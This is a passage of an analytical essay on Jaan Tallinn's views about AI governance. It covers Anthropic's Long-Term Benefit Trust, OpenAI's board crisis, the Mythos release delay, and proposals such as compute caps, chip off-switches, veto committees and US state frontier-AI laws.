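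Anthropic depends on its suppliers in much the same way. Zinner reports that Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the listing, though their shares carry no vote on general matters. Suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner adds that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Anthropic expected to keep roughly $117 billion from the share sales, more than the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September 2026, so its board could withstand a financing dispute for some time but could not easily replace the chips.

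Employees are probably the greater danger to the Trust, as they were to OpenAI's board. If the Trust's directors fired a popular chief executive without a convincing explanation, staff could threaten to follow that person elsewhere, and those with shares could see every day how much the dispute was costing them. OpenAI's employees got their way with a letter even though they had no formal say, and Anthropic's would also have a vote on one of the board seats.

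The Trust has one advantage over OpenAI's old board. When Toner and McCauley resigned, nobody with their outlook had the right to name their successors. If directors elected by the Trust gave way under pressure, the trustees could elect others, subject to the special rule for the designated seat, so anyone trying to reverse a dismissal would have to win over the trustees as well. This protection depends largely on how stubborn the five part-time trustees are. Frazier called choosing them "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

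There has been no public test of that character. On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI write, an Anthropic employee defended the Trust as a backstop and said the trustees receive reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before its release. A critic replied that the Trust had legal control but seemed to use little of it, and that Anthropic's leaders appeared to have considerable influence over its choice of directors. Both could be right, since a backstop is supposed to be idle most of the time, which also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it would work.

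### Tallinn's place at Anthropic

In interviews with Hsu and a colleague in late April 2026, Tallinn said that although he led Anthropic's first funding round, he deliberately did not take a board seat. He saw it as a conflict of interest that would have interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on what labs do. In 2023 he had told Semafor that he wanted someone he trusted on the board instead, and had argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation guided by effective altruism.

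His influence has shrunk since. As Anthropic and its board grew, each stakeholder had less say, and the company now moves so fast that he finds it hard to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He does not believe he can make any of the companies do something it does not want to do.

This weakens the first of his two reasons for investing. It also bears on the second, because replacing an indifferent shareholder with a worried one achieves little if shareholders can't influence what the company does.

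### The case against investing

Critics ask why Tallinn funds AI companies if he fears AI. In an exchange on LessWrong, one critic argued that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the other investor in that round who was identified with the safety movement. The critic added that an investment looks like an endorsement and can make it socially harder for the investor to criticize the company later.

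Tallinn replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most alternative histories he can imagine, venture capital firms fund Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for its founders. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. His donations are most needed when AI advances fastest, which is presumably also when his shares do best and he has the most to give.

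But Tallinn conceded that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if setting a policy for everyone who reasons as they do. A single worried investor who stays out changes little, because somebody else buys the shares. But if all worried investors reason that way, they all invest, and the labs get money and apparent approval from the people most inclined to object to them.

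Tallinn had brought up the theory because of Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai replied that the theory had played no part in that decision, which came from wanting to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans, being personally involved in work that might raise the risk, and acquiring a conflict of interest. Tallinn said he had used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts.

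Dai's reasons are harder for Tallinn to answer than the decision theory, because they would hold even if other investors could have replaced all his money. Anxious researchers would not have taken a venture capital firm's investment as a sign that Anthropic was a respectable place to work. Tallinn agreed that the prospect of signalling approval had made him hesitate at the time. He also thought it plausible, though he was unsure, that pointing to sympathetic investors had helped Anthropic's early recruiting. If so, he helped speed the company up, and keeping his cheques small could not have prevented that. He still did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

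Tallinn now has less say inside the company, so the case for holding the shares rests mostly on what he does with the money. He acknowledged that this policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives soon, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. The listing should make selling easier, but it does not remove the tension in funding safety work from the success of a company that he was not sure should be doing what it does.

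### The Mythos delay

In the April 2026 interviews, Tallinn softened his view of the labs without dropping his call for regulation. He said it had been pretty clear until then that companies would not regulate themselves, but that Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos model was a first serious counterexample. Anthropic had resisted the competitive pressure on labs to release whatever they had as fast as possible to attract revenue and investment, and he hoped its example would relieve that pressure on others.

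Anthropic had kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In the podcast *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey*, Lindsey, a researcher at the company, introduced it as a model "deemed too dangerous to release to the public". Tallinn had praised Anthropic in 2023 for holding back the first Claude, but he evidently thought this delay was more significant. When Hsu asked whether he had been involved in it, he said not directly.

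As an investor, Tallinn has a reason to think well of Anthropic, but the delay is evidence against the claim that a lab will never give up revenue for safety. It is much weaker evidence about whether governance schemes work, which was the subject of his 2023 remark. A scheme matters most when executives want to go ahead and someone else has to stop them. Nothing in Tallinn's account suggests that the Trust or the board forced the delay on unwilling managers. If the managers chose it themselves, the delay shows that they were cautious that spring. Their successors, or the same people under more pressure, might choose differently.

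Holding back a release also restrains a lab less than halting development would. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry did.

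## The government rules Tallinn asks for, and whether the crisis supports them

Anthropic seems willing to slow down only if the whole industry does, which is an example of the problem Tallinn wants governments to solve. In April 2023, seven months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he told Semafor that the best thing governments could do to limit AI was to impose a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power a company may use to train a new model. The crisis may have strengthened his existing case for regulation.

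### The compute cap and the pause letter

In *Pausing the AI Revolution*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast the same month, Tallinn explained why he would start with computing power. Training a frontier model took so much computing power that only a few organisations could do it, in data centres that governments could easily see. He compared this with enriching uranium for nuclear weapons, which takes a lot of energy and is hard to hide, whereas the enriched material is much harder to control once it spreads. Somebody can similarly copy or steal a trained model, so a cap applies during training, while there is still a large data centre to inspect.

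Tallinn put the risk that a single frontier training run would destroy the world at between 1% and 50%. A range that wide mostly reflects ignorance, but even 1% is far more risk than the public would accept from a power station.

In a letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the labs would not agree to one. Tallinn said that the institute wrote the letter quickly and that the six-month figure went in and out of the drafts. In April 2023 he gave two reasons for keeping it. The first was that a short pause would give people confidence that pausing was possible. The second was that if the proposal failed, it was better for a modest one to fail, because nobody could say that the labs would have agreed to six months.

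Three years later he told Hsu that the deadline was partly meant to make it obvious that no pause is feasible without government intervention. This fits the second of his earlier reasons, but it makes the letter sound more like a demonstration than it did at the time. In April 2023 he still thought the letter might lead to a real pause, with "double digit uncertainties both ways". No lab paused when a charity asked with tens of thousands of signatures behind it, which is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that only a government could have succeeded.

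### Why one careful lab cannot end a race

Tallinn's main argument for rules that bind every lab is about competition. He told Hsu's colleague in April 2026 that a company that slows down on its own only removes itself from the race, which continues without it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had hoped for a while to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. That plan stopped working when OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others appeared. Talent and ideas move between these companies, so they stay fairly close in the race.

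Two labs are enough to show the logic. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and a higher number is better for the lab.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. A gets one point more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. They would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

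If A had an excellent board that its staff and investors could not overturn, and that board insisted on slowing down, A would get 0 and B would get 4. If the danger to everyone else comes from whichever lab is fastest, the board would have achieved very little, because B would still be racing.

A law that fines either lab 2 points for racing makes slowing down the better choice for both. If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and −1 by racing. The same holds for B, so both labs slow down and get 3 each. But the law works only if the labs think they are likely enough to be caught. If they put the chance at 40%, the expected fine is 0.8 points, less than the 1 point they gain by racing, so they race again.

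The race argument, that restraining one lab would not be enough, would be just as strong if OpenAI's board had won. Had the directors kept Altman out and slowed the company down, its competitors would have carried on. The crisis is evidence for a different point, that a board may fail to restrain its own lab.

The example assumes that a lab gains by racing while its rival holds back, and a lab that took extinction seriously might disagree. If any racing, by either lab, created a danger that took 2 points from each, a lab that raced alone would get 2 and its rival −2, while two racing labs would get −1 each. A would then do best to do whatever B does, since slowing down beats racing if B slows down (3 against 2) and racing beats slowing down if B races (−1 against −2). Each lab would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. A law could create that trust, but so could promises that the labs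 could verify. One lab's visible restraint might also encourage other labs to hold back, as Tallinn hoped the Mythos delay would.

It is hard to tell which version is closer to the truth. Tallinn noted that both Hassabis and Dario Amodei called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026, which suggests that they would welcome a rule that also bound their rivals. He was cautious about such statements because acknowledging the danger makes lab leaders look more legitimate to their own staff, many of whom understand it, but he was fairly sure that many of these leaders believe what they say. Even so, with half a dozen labs and new ones arriving, a voluntary truce requires every lab to trust all the others, because a single holdout can restart the race.

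### The six priorities of 2024

By 2024 Tallinn's list of desired restrictions had six entries: data centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and global off-switches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) presented his priorities to charities and companies as areas he would consider funding. Nobody had drafted the list as a law, so how each restriction would work in practice depends a good deal on who writes the rules.

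Certification and speed limits are similar to the compute cap. Certification would restrict the training of advanced AI to data centres that met set standards, so some authority would need a register of large sites and the right to inspect them. A speed limit would restrict how quickly labs scale up, and the same authority would have to measure how much computing power they used. National governments could impose both rules within their borders, but a lab could move its training abroad unless other governments had similar rules.

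Courts could enforce liability laws, which make companies pay for harm their AI causes, without a new regulator. Liability gives a lab a reason to prevent accidents whose victims could sue, but a much weaker reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Labelling rules would require companies to disclose what AI has produced, and consumer protection agencies are well suited to enforce them. Labels would help people who might otherwise be deceived, but a lab could label everything and keep racing its competitors.

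Tallinn described a technical sketch of an off-switch to Hsu in 2024. Biologists can make an engineered organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, so that it dies if it escapes. Tallinn proposed that AI chips should likewise depend on a steady supply of signed tokens, short messages whose digital signature proves who sent them. A protected part of each chip would check the tokens and turn off the rest of the chip if they stopped arriving. He thought engineers could certainly build this, though he stressed that it was only a high-level idea.

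Whoever held the signing key would have enormous power, so thieves and hostile governments would have good reason to want it. Chips already in use would also lack the mechanism. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, has written in his newsletter that controlling AI hardware might require governments to check that chip factories can build such controls into chips, to be able to shut the factories down verifiably, and to track sales to consumers, among other things. No single country could do all of this, so a global off-switch would need a treaty, or at least the cooperation of the few countries that make advanced chips.

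### The dispute over veto committees

A veto committee would be able to block a dangerous AI project. In the LessWrong exchange about Tallinn's investments, a critic objected that the idea gave a "false sense of security". The critic argued that supposedly independent boards, trusts and committees had repeatedly failed to carry out their mandates because people with other aims could influence, restructure, ignore or overrule them. On this view, Tallinn was proposing another version of the arrangement he had called fragile in November 2023.

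Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update. He thanked the critic and said he had passed the comments to the people drafting the new version, but he did not defend the committees against the objection.

The objection works best against a committee that a lab creates for itself. If a statute created the committee and made it a crime to train a model against its decision, a chief executive could not restructure it, and employees could not defeat it by threatening to resign. But the critic's examples of failure also included public bodies: the British and American AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. The two institutes are a little unfair as examples, because neither government set up its institute as a regulator with power to block a model. Still, political appointments and lobbying can weaken a public committee just as Altman's allies weakened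 OpenAI's board, so the critic's argument also counts against other items on Tallinn's list.

The critic thought liability laws were a good idea but that successful lobbying had made them harder to pass. The critic also thought the more technical proposals could help the labs, which could comply with complicated procedures until it suited them to undermine the rules. The critic preferred measures with public support, such as citizens' assemblies on important decisions and local campaigns against new data centres.

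### From fragile boards to government rules

A week after Tallinn's remark, the legal site Lawfare published the most explicit argument for regulation based on the OpenAI crisis. In *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) called meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms "a chimera". They argued that scientific and financial pressure to push ahead was too strong, and that AI companies had no credible way to commit to moving slowly. They said society would have to use top-down government regulation if it wanted to slow AI down. Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion the following year.

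Lostri and colleagues treated the dismissal as a clash between cautious directors and commercially minded managers, and mentioned reports that researchers had warned the board about a technical breakthrough. OpenAI's later review found that the decision was not prompted by concerns about safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the crisis is a less direct example of commercial interests overriding caution than it seemed that week.

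Their conclusion was also narrower than their title. They declined to say whether regulation was the right strategy overall, and accepted that the worry about losing AI's benefits is plausible. They claimed only that if society decides to regulate AI, the rules will have to come from government.

The conclusion that government must regulate also depends on the premise that public rules would hold better than private ones under the same pressure, and the fall of a board is not direct evidence for that. A person can accept everything Tallinn said about voluntary schemes and still believe that a regulator would do no better, or would do harm.

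Lostri and colleagues compared AI with cybersecurity, where the American government had relied on voluntary frameworks for decades while companies sold insecure products. By 2023 most experts considered this approach a failure, and the Biden administration called for holding software makers more accountable. The comparison is good evidence that voluntary rules can fail in another industry, but a call for accountability doesn't show that government rules would work.

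Two of Tallinn's examples show that binding restraint is possible. He told Hsu that companies could probably have made money from cloning humans, but the world mostly did without it. He also said that a great deal of deliberate effort had limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He conceded that these cases were in some ways easier, since nobody was spending $1 trillion a year on human cloning, which was roughly his figure for spending on AI infrastructure.

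The details of the crisis also partly support the missing premise. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft offered them a place to do the same work without the charity's board. If a law had covered Microsoft too, moving there would not have freed them from the restraint. They could still have protested, but their threat to leave would have been much weaker. For the same reason, the attorneys general could later extract concessions from OpenAI that no board had secured.

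### Whether governments would hold firmer

In his April 2023 article on Tallinn, Reed Albergotti argued that regulation could not stop dangerous AI even if the danger were real. He wrote that creating killer robots might soon take "nothing more than a laptop". He thought the American government would have more control if it hired top researchers and developed AI itself, as it had done with other technologies after the Second World War.

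Training the most capable models has so far required more and more hardware, and a compute cap relies on that trend. But Albergotti has a point about models that already exist, and Tallinn partly agrees with him. In 2024 Tallinn said that people now had minds comparable to a human's that could run from a USB stick. He also expected the skill and equipment needed to do great harm to become more common each year. A cap would have to fall as methods improved, and it would not affect models that people had already copied. It would give researchers more time, perhaps several years, which is worth a great deal if they can use it to make AI safer and much less if they can't.

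China is the other difficulty, since a rule that binds only American labs leaves China free to race. In 2023 Tallinn said that China was not racing as intensely as the American labs were racing each other, but that international agreements would become more important after about two years. Three years later he admitted he had little insight into what lay behind the Chinese government's "reasonable" statements, and argued that nobody should assume cooperation was impossible.

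Even an enforceable rule might be a bad one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* treats slowing AI as a possible benefit but warns that governments could do it counterproductively, and that someone could use a new regulatory apparatus to concentrate power in a few companies. It also advises against rules that disadvantage cautious labs and countries. This last danger follows from the race argument, because a rule that only careful labs obey would give the others the lead.

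Companies may also prevent strong rules from passing. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* that American AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". Tegmark leads a campaign for such standards and is not neutral, but Tallinn's experience was similar. He told Hsu in April 2026 that trying to shape regulation by talking to legislators had not gone far with the current American administration. He called the American government the most powerful player in AI but "deeply conflicted", because almost all its economic and competitive advantage comes from the companies it would have to restrain.

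OpenAI's old directors similarly depended on the people they were supposed to control. A government is far more independent than six directors and can survive the failure of any one lab. But if its economy and its rivalry with China come to depend on AI, it may have the legal power to stop the labs and still be afraid to use it.

### Public demand and the state laws

After the pause letter failed, the Future of Life Institute issued a statement in 2025 on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As Tallinn described it, the statement asked for wide support from both society and scientists before anyone rushed to build a system that humans would probably lose control of. Unlike the letter's six-month pause, this condition could not be met just by waiting.

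Tallinn told Hsu that lobbying had stalled, so he was turning towards creating popular demand for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act. He thought the main obstacle was that most voters cared too little about AI. He said people in the West call AI bad when asked about it, but do not mention it when asked more generally what is bad. He did not want to campaign only on more familiar worries such as jobs, because solving those would not remove the risk of extinction.

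His donations fit this account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 2026 grants from Tallinn of $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and $807,000 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

Some American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*, New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to assess frontier models and implement the law. Illinois has passed a similar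 law.

These laws make labs disclose some safety information that they could previously keep private. They are much weaker than what Tallinn asked for. None of them limits the computing power a lab may use, makes it ask permission before training a model, or gives anyone a switch to turn the model off. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. In the two-lab example, a fine that size would reduce the gains from racing very little.

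The laws also let the companies decide much of what their safety frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, with a commitment to notify the authorities when a lab crosses one. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

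Tallinn still funds voluntary schemes while he waits for stronger laws. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting inspections between frontier labs, in which the labs would help check each other's security under independent supervision before releasing a model. No law would require labs to take part, so he evidently thinks some voluntary arrangements are still worth having.
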